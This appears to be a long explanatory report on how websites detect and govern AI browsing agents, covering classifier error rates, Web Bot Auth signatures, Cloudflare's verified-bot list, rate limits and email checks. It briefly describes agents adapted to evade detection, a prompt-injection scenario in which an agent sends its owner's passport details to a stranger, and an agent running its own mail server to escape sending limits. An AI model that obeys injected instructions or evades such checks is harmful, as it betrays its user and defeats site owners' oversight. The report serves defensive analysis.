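One reason is that the free products seem to rely on the most basic evidence. Bot Fight Mode apparently looks only for data-centre traffic, and in Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's AI controls seem to have caught only the agent that identifies itself. Neither helps against an agent that runs on home broadband and doesn't identify itself.

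The other reason is that the classifiers had an easier job than a commercial product, which has to judge thousands of kinds of visitor, including software released last week. Each classifier chose from a short list of visitors, and had been trained on both those visitors and the pages they visited. Wang and colleagues say that theirs is not built to identify an agent outside the seven. The tasks were also simple. A fourth project, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude driving Chrome, in which the agent's work included filling in a test form, opening three links on Wikipedia and ticking a checkbox. People on a real airline site compare fares in several tabs and leave to find their passports, which could confuse a classifier trained only on simple sessions.

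No one in the three main studies tried to defeat the classifiers. Wang and colleagues note that the agents, as shipped, do not actively evade detection, and they expect an arms race. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) tested in November what happens when the agent's side adapts. Their agent gained access to 89% of the pages in a benchmark that other researchers had built for this purpose, 12 percentage points more than the best previously published result. It also passed every check in a second benchmark of their own. Defenders can adapt too. *Detecting Bot Detection* describes an experiment in which 20 commercial bot services evaded detection 45% to 53% of the time, until an improved method cut evasion by nearly half.

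The woman in Leeds won't disguise her agent herself. But OpenClaw is open source, so if one developer makes it harder to recognise, everyone who installs the next version could benefit. The near-perfect scores are therefore best read as results for agents that nobody had yet tried to disguise.

### What a 1% error rate does

Even if agents did not adapt to evade detection, a site could not simply block every visitor that one of these classifiers flagged. Most visitors are people, so even a small error rate would mean blocking many of them.

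Suppose a travel site has 1,000,000 sessions a month, and agents account for 2% of them. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans.

- Of 20,000 agent sessions, it flags 19,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of 980,000 human sessions, it flags 9,800.

The site has flagged 28,800 sessions, and 9,800 of them, about a third, belong to people. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are agents, d the share of agents the detector catches and f the share of humans it flags by mistake, then

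share of flagged sessions that are human = (1 − p)f / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p, the share of sessions run by agents, which the site doesn't know. With the same detector, people would account for about 9% of flagged sessions if agents made up 10% of all sessions, and 84% if agents made up 0.2%.

If agents make up 2% of traffic, the site can misflag no more than about one person in a thousand if humans are to be only 5% of the visitors it flags. None of the studies tested enough people to show that a classifier is that accurate. Kang and colleagues' classifier misjudged none of its 30 humans, but a detector that wrongly flags one person in eleven would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes with 30 people. A perfect record with 56 students would not rule out a true rate of 5% either, and students are not a random sample of an airline's customers. At 5%, the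 travel site would flag 49,000 people along with its 19,000 agents.

The harm from wrongly flagging 9,800 customers depends on what the site does next. If it shows flagged visitors a tick-box, those customers lose a few seconds each and hardly any complain. But a tick-box does little against the agents that are hardest to detect, because they are also the ones that got past the challenges. Refusing the booking would stop those agents, but it would also turn away 9,800 customers who have done nothing wrong and may not be able to prove it. A vendor that sets its product to let doubtful visitors through may be making the choice its clients would make, so part of the gap between the products and the classifiers could be deliberate.

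### Detecting agents and detecting harm

Most of the 19,000 flagged agents, which have so far counted as successes, were probably booking flights for someone. Fayolle and colleagues themselves note that a site may want to admit an agent that is buying a train ticket while keeping other bots out.

The travel site example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 agent sessions and 1 in 1,000 human sessions involve a stolen card. Agents then commit 200 thefts and people commit 980. If the site refuses every session its detector flags, it turns away 28,800 sessions and prevents about 200 of the 1,180 thefts, 190 by agents and about 10 by people. Five-sixths of the thefts still happen, even though the example assumes that agents are ten times as likely as people to be thieves, an assumption that favors blocking.

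A check for stolen cards works better because it covers both groups. Banks also have trouble telling an agent from the customer it acts for, but they can refuse a stolen card without making that distinction.

Agent detection also doesn't help when a harmless agent turns harmful. If the Leeds agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and sends its owner's passport details to a stranger, its browser, address and typing are the same as they were a minute earlier. A site that had already recognised and admitted the agent could detect the change only from the passport number or the unfamiliar recipient.

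For some services, though, the presence of an agent is itself the problem. A concert hall that limits sales to two tickets per person wants its buyers to be people. A forum may object to an agent's post even if it is polite and accurate, because its members came to talk to each other, and a filter has no stolen card or malicious link to detect. Publishers who object to copying are an intermediate case, since one agent reading one article does about as much damage as one human reader, and the harm comes from copying at scale. Cost still gives publishers some protection. Fayolle and colleagues point out that an agent needs an advanced model and a full browser for work that a scraper does with a short script. For now, this limits very large operations to those who can afford them, though Fayolle and colleagues expect the cost gap to narrow.

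## Signed requests that prove which agent is calling

Bot detection relies on clues that a visitor did not mean to leave, but some makers of agents want websites to recognise their agents and stop sending them puzzles and error pages. Until recently such an agent could identify itself in two ways, and Cloudflare has explained why both work badly. It could put its name in the User-Agent line, which is easy to fake. Or its maker could publish the internet addresses it uses, but companies that rent the same hosting may share an address, and addresses change when the maker moves to other servers.

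Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, has the agent sign each request with a cryptographic key. A site that checks the signature can tell ChatGPT's agent from a script that claims to be it. It is less clear how signatures would help with an agent that has no company behind it.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone holding the public key can check that message and signature belong together. In Ed25519, the scheme that Cloudflare accepts for Web Bot Auth, the private key is in essence a large secret number a. The public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that everyone using the scheme shares. Computing A from a is quick, but no publicly known method gets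 back from A to a in any useful time. To sign a message M, the signer takes a second secret number r, different for every message, and computes

R = rB and S = r + H(R, A, M) × a

where H is a hash, read as a number. The signature consists of R and S. The verifier accepts it if

SB = R + H(R, A, M) × A

The two sides agree because multiplying S by B gives rB plus the hash times aB, where rB is R and aB is A. If somebody changes one character of the message, the hash changes and the equation fails.

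### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Suppose a travel company hosts an agent that books flights and wants the airline in the Lisbon example to recognise it. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a page of technical documentation, sets out the procedure for sites behind Cloudflare:

1. The company generates an Ed25519 key pair with a standard tool.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own website. It also signs the directory, once for each key, so that a stranger can't copy the file to another site and register it there.
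3. It gives Cloudflare the directory's address. Cloudflare needs this step for its own list of recognised bots.
4. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the domain it is contacting, along with the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a tag stating the purpose.
5. It sends the result in three extra headers.
6. Cloudflare looks up the public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the equation and the expiry time.

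The documentation includes a sample request, whose parts work as follows (long values shortened):

| Part | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent header | signature-agent.test, as a full https address in quotes | Where to find the key directory |
| Covered parts | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The signature covers the target domain and the header above |
| created | 1735689600 | Time of signing in seconds since 1970, here midnight UTC on 1 January 2025 |
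| expires | 1735693200 | One hour later |
| keyid | poqkLGiy… | A hash of the public key, which picks out the right key in the directory |
| alg | ed25519 | The signature scheme |
| nonce | e8N7S2MF… | A random value for one use only |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates this signature from those made for other purposes |
| Signature header | jdq0SqOw… | The signature itself |

A dishonest website might copy these headers from an agent's visit and present them to a bank, in what is called a replay. The target domain prevents this because the bank's server would rebuild the signed text with its own domain instead of the other site's, and the check would fail. The expiry time limits reuse on the original site. Cloudflare says that a minute is often long enough for a request to arrive, so the hour in the sample is longer than usually needed. A server can also record the nonces it has seen and refuse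 any request that reuses one.

The sample signature covers little else, however, and leaves out the page the agent is asking for and whatever it types into a form. Unless the airline checked nonces, anyone who obtained the headers could attach them to a different request to the same airline during that hour. An agent can sign more than the minimum, including other headers and the whole query (the part of a web address after the question mark). An airline that takes bookings from agents that sign their requests should probably require this fuller signature.

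### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the sender controls a private key matching a public key in the directory. If the airline trusts the company that runs the directory, and that company has kept its key safe, the airline knows whose agent is calling.

A signed request doesn't show whether the agent will behave. Cloudflare writes in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), "Identity alone doesn't guarantee a bot will behave responsibly". Reyzelman (2026) makes the same complaint in *Intent, Not Identity* about the web's new identity systems for agents, which tell a site which agent is calling but not whether to let it in.

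The signature also does not prove that the user agreed to the request. The signing software adds its headers to any request the model generates, including one caused by a prompt injection.

The signature helps mostly after something has gone wrong. The airline can complain to a named company or block its agent from then on, without guessing which visitors to block. This assumes the company cares about its reputation, so Cloudflare sets conditions for being on its list.

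### Joining Cloudflare's list, and leaving it

In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced Cloudflare's category of "signed agents". End users generally direct these agents, whereas a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot does one job for its owner. To qualify, an agent also had to comply with Cloudflare's policy and use infrastructure or a remote browser that signed its requests with signatures that Cloudflare validated.

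On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged these agents into its list of Verified bots. Its current policy, *Verified bots*, lets a bot identify itself with a signature, with a published address list and a stable User-Agent, or through reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name belonging to an address. The bot must also be non-abusive, which means it obeys robots.txt, keeps its request rate reasonable, and has no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

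The old distinction remains as a label. A "Direct" bot has one operator, and only that operator can send requests in its name. An "Intermediary" is a service that many people use, so a site may trust the company running it without trusting every customer. Cloudflare calls this "transitive trust", and is experimenting with a header that forwards information about the end user. Customers on its Enterprise plan who also have Bot Management can write a firewall rule for signed intermediaries as a group, using a field documented in Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*.

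Bot operators apply to Cloudflare through a form that asks what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who runs it. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators*, a Cloudflare blog post, that yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023 and that staff can no longer review them all by hand. Software now checks whether the bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its User-Agent pattern is specific enough, and whether its claimed method of verification works. Staff review doubtful cases. The automatic checks establish who the bot is, but Cloudflare mostly learns how it behaves from its later traffic.

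Under the policy, an operator can lose its place for reasons such as listing addresses that other services also use, leaving security holes unpatched, letting an attacker take over the service's addresses, or sending traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose.

In 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers in their firewalls, and they complained that this had not worked. Cloudflare also added rules against what it called stealth crawling, because removing Perplexity from the list had no effect on visits that didn't use its name.

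Cloudflare now plans a milder penalty than removal. According to *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026), Verified bots that ignore robots.txt or an HTTP 429 ("too many requests") reply will drop to a lower band of trust. Each customer will choose the threshold. Cloudflare announced the plan in October without a start date.

### Who signs, and how settled the standard is

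Lee's post named four founding members: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent; Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block; and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out cloud browsers. Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, went into the same category. OpenAI publishes its keys on the chatgpt.com domain, according to Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* gives an example of the header from Shopify's online store. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for purchases by agents on Web Bot Auth.

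At a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, slides on Google's bot-detection service, reCAPTCHA, described agents as "guilty by association" because systems that fight abuse put much of their effort into finding automation. The slides concluded that agents will need special treatment to succeed. Browserbase, one of the agents' suppliers, compares its signature to a passport and concedes that a passport's usefulness depends on how many parties accept it.

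The method of signing web requests is a finished IETF standard, RFC 9421. The parts specific to bots, meaning the key directory and the rules for using it, are still drafts in the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, which makes them risky to build on. The IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025) notes that drafts last six months at most and can be replaced at any time. Cloudflare's documentation follows the third revision of the directory draft, in which the Signature-Agent header is a plain quoted address. Later drafts changed the header's format, so a developer who follows the newest one will produce requests that fail verification at Cloudflare, probably the most important verifier.

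### Telling apart the users behind one agent

Signatures don't address the problem of transitive trust, because a hosted agent may send requests for many people, all with the same signature and from the same servers. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare discussed this problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* on 5 November 2026.

Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports Becker's argument about "personal AI agents", such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which take instructions from a person and control a cloud computer or browser. The agent hides the person from the website. VPNs have long done the same, but a site could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Becker argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents, though Rijo points out that he gives no figure for agent traffic today and no date for when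 it might overtake human browsing.

Becker derives from this the Intermediation Principle, which holds that users and sites should keep the business relationship and security responsibilities they would have had if the user had visited the site herself. The site should be able to recognise the user, serve her, and hold her accountable. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, because an agent can do things no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

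The Hashed User ID lets a shop act against one fraudster's account without blocking the agent's other users. Until now, the shop had to put up with him or refuse everyone using that agent. A hash always turns the same input into the same code, and the code doesn't readily reveal the input, so the shop can recognise a returning offender without being told his name.

If the operator gave a user the same code on every site, sites could compare records and work out where she had been. A different code for each site would make that harder, but a ban at one shop would then not carry over to others. Either way, a ban is probably only as reliable as the operator's sign-up checks, since a fraudster who can open a second account would presumably get a second code.

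Becker also proposes a four-level scale of user identity. A scale of this kind seems sensible, because a shop that may face a disputed payment needs to know more about its visitor than a news site serving one article does. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to turn these ideas into open standards, and the coalition is to take the work to the IETF and other standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members.

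### Why nobody can vouch for a local agent

Becker's main argument covers agents hosted away from the user's device. He discusses local agents such as OpenClaw, and agents in a user's own browser, separately near the end, which makes sense because his central problem hardly arises with them. When the agent in Leeds opens the airline's site in its owner's browser, the airline can still recognise the owner, serve her and hold her accountable, though it doesn't know that software is doing the clicking.

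The agent could still sign its requests. Its owner can generate a key in a minute and, if she has a website, publish the public half there. The airline could then see that today's visitor holds the same key as last month's, and might come to trust it. But someone trying to cheat the airline could easily make a new key for each attempt, so the airline has no reason to treat a request signed with an unknown key better than an unsigned one. It has more reason to trust OpenAI's key because OpenAI has a reputation to lose and can't easily start again under another name.

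The software's developers might sign requests for their users. If OpenClaw shipped with a private key, though, anyone who downloaded the program could copy the key. A signature would then prove only that the sender had a copy of a free program, and one abuser could get the key blocked for everyone. The developers could instead keep the key on their own server and sign each request there. That would work, but it would make them operators who could see which sites each user's agent visits and refuse to sign its requests.

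Goose is the closest thing to a test case, but how it fits is unclear. In Cloudflare's announcement, Block engineer Douwe Osinga said that Goose's makers designed it to run locally and that Web Bot Auth would let sites trust it. But Lee presented all four founding members as services that provide customers with remote browsers, and her conditions call for the browsing infrastructure to sign requests. A copy of Goose on someone's laptop seems to fit only if it browses through a platform that signs for it.

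Cloudflare's "Direct" label would in principle suit a private person whose bot nobody else can use, but she might not want it. If she used one key everywhere, it would identify her on every site more reliably than a cookie does, and she couldn't discard it without losing whatever trust sites had placed in it. Using a separate key for each site would avoid this tracking, but then no site could rely on what another had learned about her.

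A site could vouch for agents itself. The airline might let customers register an agent's key in their account settings and limit what that key may do. A valid signature would then show that the customer had authorised the agent, and nobody would need a worldwide list. But the customer would have to choose to declare her agent, and she has little reason to if it can already get in by passing as Chrome.

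### Extra access for signed agents, or none for unsigned ones

A site can give signed agents a benefit, such as exemption from puzzles, and treat all other visitors as before. Or it can require all automated visitors to sign their requests and refuse those that don't.

The first policy changes nothing for the Leeds agent. It doesn't affect a thief's agent either, because the thief leaves the signature off. It helps well-behaved hosted agents and the site owners who want their business. It also lets sites put agents in a queue. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe plans to make legitimate automated visitors, such as shopping agents, wait their turn instead of turning them away.

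The second policy, refusing unsigned automation, doesn't fully solve the problem of local agents, because requests from people don't carry these signatures either. To refuse agents and admit people, the site has to detect which unsigned visitors are agents, and that detection makes errors.

As more agents sign their requests, people make up a larger share of the sessions that the detector flags. On the example travel site, which had 20,000 agent sessions a month, that share was about a third. Suppose that half of the agents now sign and the site lets them through without running the detector. The detector flags 9,500 of the remaining 10,000 agent sessions and still flags 9,800 human ones, so people make up 51% of the total. If nine in ten agents sign, the figure is 84%. The site inconveniences as many customers as before but catches far fewer agents. However, the agents that still don't sign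 probably include most of the troublemakers, so each one the site catches may matter more.

Better detectors would change this calculation, and Cloudflare is trying to build them. Its Precursor system monitors behaviour throughout a session, whereas a CAPTCHA checks once. Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in one day across 73,438 sites, and say that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit. They also found that sessions often pass from a person to an agent and back. This is a problem for any rule that classes each visitor as signed or unsigned, because the same visitor may send unsigned requests while she compares fares and signed ones when her agent checks out.

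Signing can get an agent blocked. Lee mentions that requests signed by Cloudflare's cloud browser always receive a bot score of 1, which on Cloudflare's scale marks them as certainly automated. An agent that declares itself also falls under the site's Agent setting. If the flight-comparison site blocks agents on pages with advertisements, it turns away the travel company's signed agent but serves the page to the one in Leeds, which looks like Chrome. Something like this probably happened to Manus in Wang and colleagues' test. An operator whose agent fails wherever it identifies itself will be tempted to stop signing.

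Where only programs send requests, such as to an API, the owner can refuse every request without a recognised key and not inconvenience any human visitors. On ordinary web pages, the owner would have to ask people for proof too, through a login or perhaps an anonymous credential that shows a visitor is within some limit without identifying them.

If enough sites accepted only signed requests from agents, people running fully local agents would have to send their browsing through a company such as Browserbase, which signs the requests. The model could stay on the owner's machine, but the agent would once again depend on a company that can see the pages it opens and close the account. This would restore part of the control that disappeared with the model provider, but it would make private use of an agent harder for everyone, while someone with a stolen login and a browser that looks like an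 ordinary person's could carry on as before.

### One company's list

Cloudflare alone decides who counts as Verified on the many websites it filters. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes signatures as a technique but objects to Cloudflare having this control. According to Agent Community, an applicant must satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and an entry lapses if its traffic stops. It calls this quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web. An agent that books a flight every few months would never reach such a minimum. Cloudflare's current policy page doesn't list a minimum, but it doesn't offer private users a separate route either.

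Cloudflare also has a conflict of interest, because it runs a cloud browser and judges competing ones. Applicants may struggle to find out why Cloudflare rejected them. Laxman promised in August that operators would see the reason for a rejection and how to fix it, but Cloudflare now says in its documentation that the dashboard doesn't show the reason and that applicants should contact support.

In Cloudflare's reply, Laxman stresses that each site owner decides what to allow. PPC Land reports that the company has also proposed an open format for registries. Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format so that any server can use it, and other organisations can publish theirs, perhaps for one industry or one kind of agent. A site would then choose the lists it trusts. A site can also check signatures without Cloudflare. Cloudflare customers who want to do this on their own servers have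 to ask support to switch off Cloudflare's verification.

These answers deal with the technical side of the objection fairly well, since the signatures would work with a rival list. It is more doubtful that a rival list will matter, because an operator gains most from being on the list that most websites use, and the owner of a small site on a free plan is unlikely to look for a second one. In the Perplexity case, one decision by Cloudflare changed the rules for every customer who used its managed rules. Separate site owners could not have acted as fast, which is an advantage if websites are to stop dangerous agents. But an agent's maker that objected would have to appeal to Cloudflare itself.

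## Email, social platforms and APIs: accounts, quotas and rate limits

A service that requires users to log in can limit an AI agent without identifying it as one. For example, a mail provider can cap the number of messages an account sends each day. The service counts each account's actions, blocks the account when the count gets too high, and closes it if the problem continues. This avoids the errors of bot detection and doesn't require a list of approved agents. How well it works depends on how much harm an agent can do within the limit and how easy it is to open another account.

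### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many actions one account, key or address may take in a given time. Many services enforce it with a method known as the token bucket. The server keeps an imaginary bucket for each account. The bucket holds at most C tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and if none are left, the server refuses the request or makes it wait. The server only has to store the number of tokens and the time of the last request, because it can work out the rest when the next one arrives:

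tokens now = min(C, tokens then + r × seconds since then)

Suppose an email API gives every customer a bucket of 60 tokens and refills it at one token a second. An agent that has been idle for an hour goes into a loop and sends 200 requests at once. The server accepts 60 and refuses 140. If the agent keeps retrying, one more request gets through each second, and the last of the 200 succeeds 140 seconds after the burst. Had the agent sent one request every two seconds, the server would have refused none. The most that one account can do in T seconds is

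C + rT

which here comes to 3,660 requests in an hour and 86,460 in a day. The capacity C therefore decides how much an agent can do before anybody has time to notice, and the refill rate r decides how much it can do over a week.

Some services enforce daily caps with a sliding window, which counts everything the account did in the past 24 hours. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that may write to 10,000 outside recipients a day. If it writes to 6,000 at six in the morning and 4,000 at three in the afternoon, it can't write to any more until six the next morning, when the first 6,000 drop out of the count. A sliding window never lets through more than its limit in any 24 hours, whereas a bucket that holds 10,000 tokens and gains 10,000 a day could let through almost 20,000 on the first day, because it starts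 full.

A service can also delay requests instead of refusing them. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, limits a mailbox to 30 messages a minute and can hold the excess for later minutes, according to Palisade's *How do Exchange Online sending and receiving limits work*. If an agent is sending messages it shouldn't, the delay gives its owner a chance to stop it while most of them are still waiting.

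Sites without logins have to count requests by internet address, which works less well because many people can share one. In Cloudflare's example, a site allows each client ten requests a second, but might allow 100 from an address it identifies as a VPN. A single scraper behind the VPN could then use up the allowance meant for ten people.

Rate limits only help against harm that grows with volume, such as spam, scraping or password guessing. If a hidden instruction told the Leeds agent to email its owner's passport details to a stranger, a daily sending limit would not stop it, because that takes only one message.

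### What another account costs

If one account may do L things a day, N accounts may do N × L. Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails* gives the cap for a personal Gmail account as 500 emails a day, after which the user has to wait between 1 and 24 hours. Somebody who wants to send a million emails in a day therefore needs 2,000 accounts. In effect, the cap puts a price on each message:

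cost per message = price of an account ÷ messages it sends before the provider closes it

Suppose a spammer pays $1 for an account that sends 1,000 emails in the two days before the provider closes it. A million emails then cost $1,000. If the provider closes each account after 50 emails, a million cost $20,000. Closing accounts twenty times sooner raises the spammer's costs as much as making accounts twenty times more expensive, and it doesn't burden honest customers, provided the provider closes the right accounts.

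Opening accounts used to take human labour, but an agent can now fill in a sign-up form and solve many CAPTCHAs. The price of an account therefore depends mostly on things an agent can't produce by itself. A service may send a code to a phone number and limit how many accounts each number can open, so a spammer has to buy or rent numbers. Payment cards are harder to get in bulk because a bank has usually checked who holds them, though a stolen card may work for a while. An identity document costs even more, but asking for one also puts off honest customers, and few services outside banking do so.

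Email providers can also make new accounts wait for higher sending limits. A trial account on Google Workspace, the paid version of Gmail for organisations, can send 500 messages a day. Google raises this to 2,000 after the organisation has paid at least $100 in total, but the increase can take up to 75 days. On Microsoft's free mail service, Outlook.com, new accounts have a low quota until they build up some credibility. Microsoft's *Sending limits in Outlook.com* advises users who want a higher limit to keep their phone number up to date and use its sign-in app.

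| Account | Daily sending cap |
|---|---|
| Personal Gmail | 500 emails |
| Google Workspace, free trial | 500 messages |
| Google Workspace, paid | 2,000 messages, to at most 3,000 outside recipients |
| Outlook.com with a Microsoft 365 subscription | 5,000 recipients, at most 1,000 of them new to the sender |
| Exchange Online, one mailbox | 10,000 recipients |

Outlook.com's separate cap on new recipients seems well chosen because it limits spammers, who write almost entirely to strangers, without affecting someone like a choir secretary who emails the same 300 people every week.

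Microsoft also caps the whole organisation on Exchange Online, so that a customer can't multiply its allowance simply by adding mailboxes. With n paid email licences, an organisation may write each day to

500 × n^0.7 + 9,500

outside recipients. One licence gives 10,000 recipients, two give 10,312, ten give 12,006 and a hundred give 22,059. The second licence adds only 312. But ten separate organisations with one licence each would get 100,000 between them, so the formula gives a spammer a reason to register new organisations.

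In August 2026 Microsoft announced lower email quotas for new organisations, scheduled for release between September and November. Under *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new organisation gets 10% of the normal quota for about its first month and 25% for the second. This reduces the number of recipients an organisation with one licence can reach in its first 60 days from 600,000 to about 105,000. Microsoft also cut the daily quota for trial organisations from 5,000 recipients to 500.

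Caps can also be too strict for honest customers. Microsoft had planned to limit each Exchange Online mailbox to 2,000 outside recipients a day (*Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit*). In January 2026 it cancelled the plan and promised to fight spam in ways that would disrupt customers' work less (Microsoft, 2026).

Extra accounts on social platforms seem to be cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that old Reddit accounts are for sale and that one seller charges $0.02 for an upvote. At that price, about 40 cents would buy enough upvotes to bring a planted post level with the posts that chatbots quote. These figures come from a small site that relied on the seller's own price list, but they suggest that a cap on votes per account would not hinder anyone with a modest budget.

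### How a mail provider judges a sender

When the woman in Leeds sends the itinerary, her brother's provider knows nothing about her or her agent. It judges the domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) and the server that delivered the message, using three checks:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
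- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server signs the message, as in Web Bot Auth, and the domain's owner publishes the public key.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The receiving server checks that the address the reader sees belongs to the domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

DMARC is necessary because an email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address, which is much like the return address on a letter, and the reader sees the address in the "From" line. SPF checks only the envelope address, so a fraudster could put his own domain there, pass SPF, and still show the reader an airline's address. DMARC catches the mismatch. The airline also publishes an instruction that tells the receiving server whether to do nothing special, treat such messages as suspicious or reject them.

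Google and Microsoft set stricter rules for bulk senders:

| | Personal Gmail accounts | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | A domain that sends more than 5,000 emails a day |
| Checks for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Checks for everyone else | SPF or DKIM | Recommended only |
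| In force since | February 2024, with tougher enforcement since November 2025 | May 2025 |
| If a bulk sender fails the checks | Spam folder, or temporary or permanent rejection | Junk folder, then possible rejection |

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Google adds up the mail from all of a domain's subdomains, so a sender can't stay below the bulk-sender threshold by splitting mail between them. A domain that has reached the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains that Microsoft counts mail by the domain in the visible "From" line.

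Passing these checks shows only which domain sent the message. Google then looks at the domain's history, especially how often recipients report its mail as spam. In its *Email sender guidelines*, Google tells senders to keep that rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Google doesn't help bulk senders above 0.3% with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

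Gmail also has quotas for each domain and each IP address, and Google advises new senders to start with a few messages and increase slowly. Gmail may slow down mail from a sender that suddenly doubles its volume. A sender that exceeds its quota should stop for at least ten minutes and then resume with a single connection. An agent that takes over a newly registered domain therefore can't send a large burst of email on its first day.

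These rules work well against bulk spam, but they don't stop a careful fraudster. He can register a domain and set up all three checks in an afternoon, and if he writes to twenty chosen people a day, he stays far below every threshold. A language model can research each target and write a plausible personal email that fewer people will report. At that volume the receiving provider has to rely on examining links and attachments, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. Google's sender requirements cover only mail to personal accounts, so a company that uses Workspace is protected mainly by Google's ordinary spam filter.

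### Running a mail server at home

An agent could get around its email provider's daily sending limit by running its own mail server. The software is free, and an agent that can use a command line can probably install it. Suppose the Leeds agent does this on its owner's machine and sends the itinerary straight to her brother's email provider.

Her home broadband address made the agent look like an ordinary customer on the airline's website, but it makes email the agent sends from there more likely to be refused or delayed. Home connections often have dynamic addresses, which the broadband company can reassign, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* warn that Outlook.com may not accept connections from them. Google and Microsoft also want a reverse DNS record, which lets them look up the server's name from its address. The broadband company controls that record, and Google can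 slow or block messages if it is missing. Many broadband companies also block the port that mail servers use to reach each other.

She could instead rent a small server with a fixed address, buy a domain and publish the right records. The itinerary would then probably arrive, because Google has few requirements for people who send only a few messages. But the agent would depend on a hosting company and a domain registrar, either of which could cut it off. If she shared the address with other customers, their spam would also damage her reputation as a sender.

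Her brother's provider would still apply its own quotas and count complaints. For a new domain with no history, those limits are probably tighter than the 500 emails a day that a personal Gmail account allows.

### Rules for automated accounts on X, Reddit and WhatsApp

Social platforms limit accounts in the same way, but several also have rules about automation. X allows bots, but its *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry a label, say in its profile who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, turning on the label also connects the manager's own account, so readers can see who is responsible. A bot that doesn't declare itself doesn't get a label this way.

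Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, anyone who wants to run an AI bot that replies to people needs X's written approval. X bans automated likes altogether. It also forbids running several accounts for the same purpose or registering duplicate apps to get around its limits, because either would multiply a user's allowance.

X can block some automated replies without having to detect automation. In February 2026 it changed its API so that a program can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the program's account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). X can apply the rule to every API request because all of them come from programs.

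The change doesn't affect replies that people type on the website. X forbids scripts there and threatens permanent suspension, but it first has to detect them. That is hard when an agent types replies into its owner's Chrome, since the classifiers struggled to tell agents from people. Tighter API rules may therefore move some bots to the website, where X has less information about them. OpenTweet (2026), a company that sells posting tools, says agents can still post original messages from their owners' accounts through the API, so at least the operators who follow X's rules have little reason to switch.

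Reddit mostly leaves accounts alone until they look suspicious. Since 31 March 2026 it has shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of approved automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). If an unlabelled account shows signs of being a bot, such as posting unusually fast, Reddit may ask it to prove that a person is there. Users do this with Face ID or a passkey, a login key stored on their device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the aim is to confirm that there is a person, "not who that person is", as quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

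If Reddit challenged the woman in Leeds, she could touch the fingerprint reader and let her agent go on posting. The check shows that a person is near the device, but not who writes the posts, and Reddit doesn't forbid people to write posts with AI. It takes the owner of one account a second or two and somebody with a thousand accounts far longer, so its main effect is to add to the work of running many accounts. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) puts Reddit's removals of bot and spam accounts at about 100,000 a day. That is a lot of enforcement, but it also shows that accounts are still easy enough to open that people keep replacing them.

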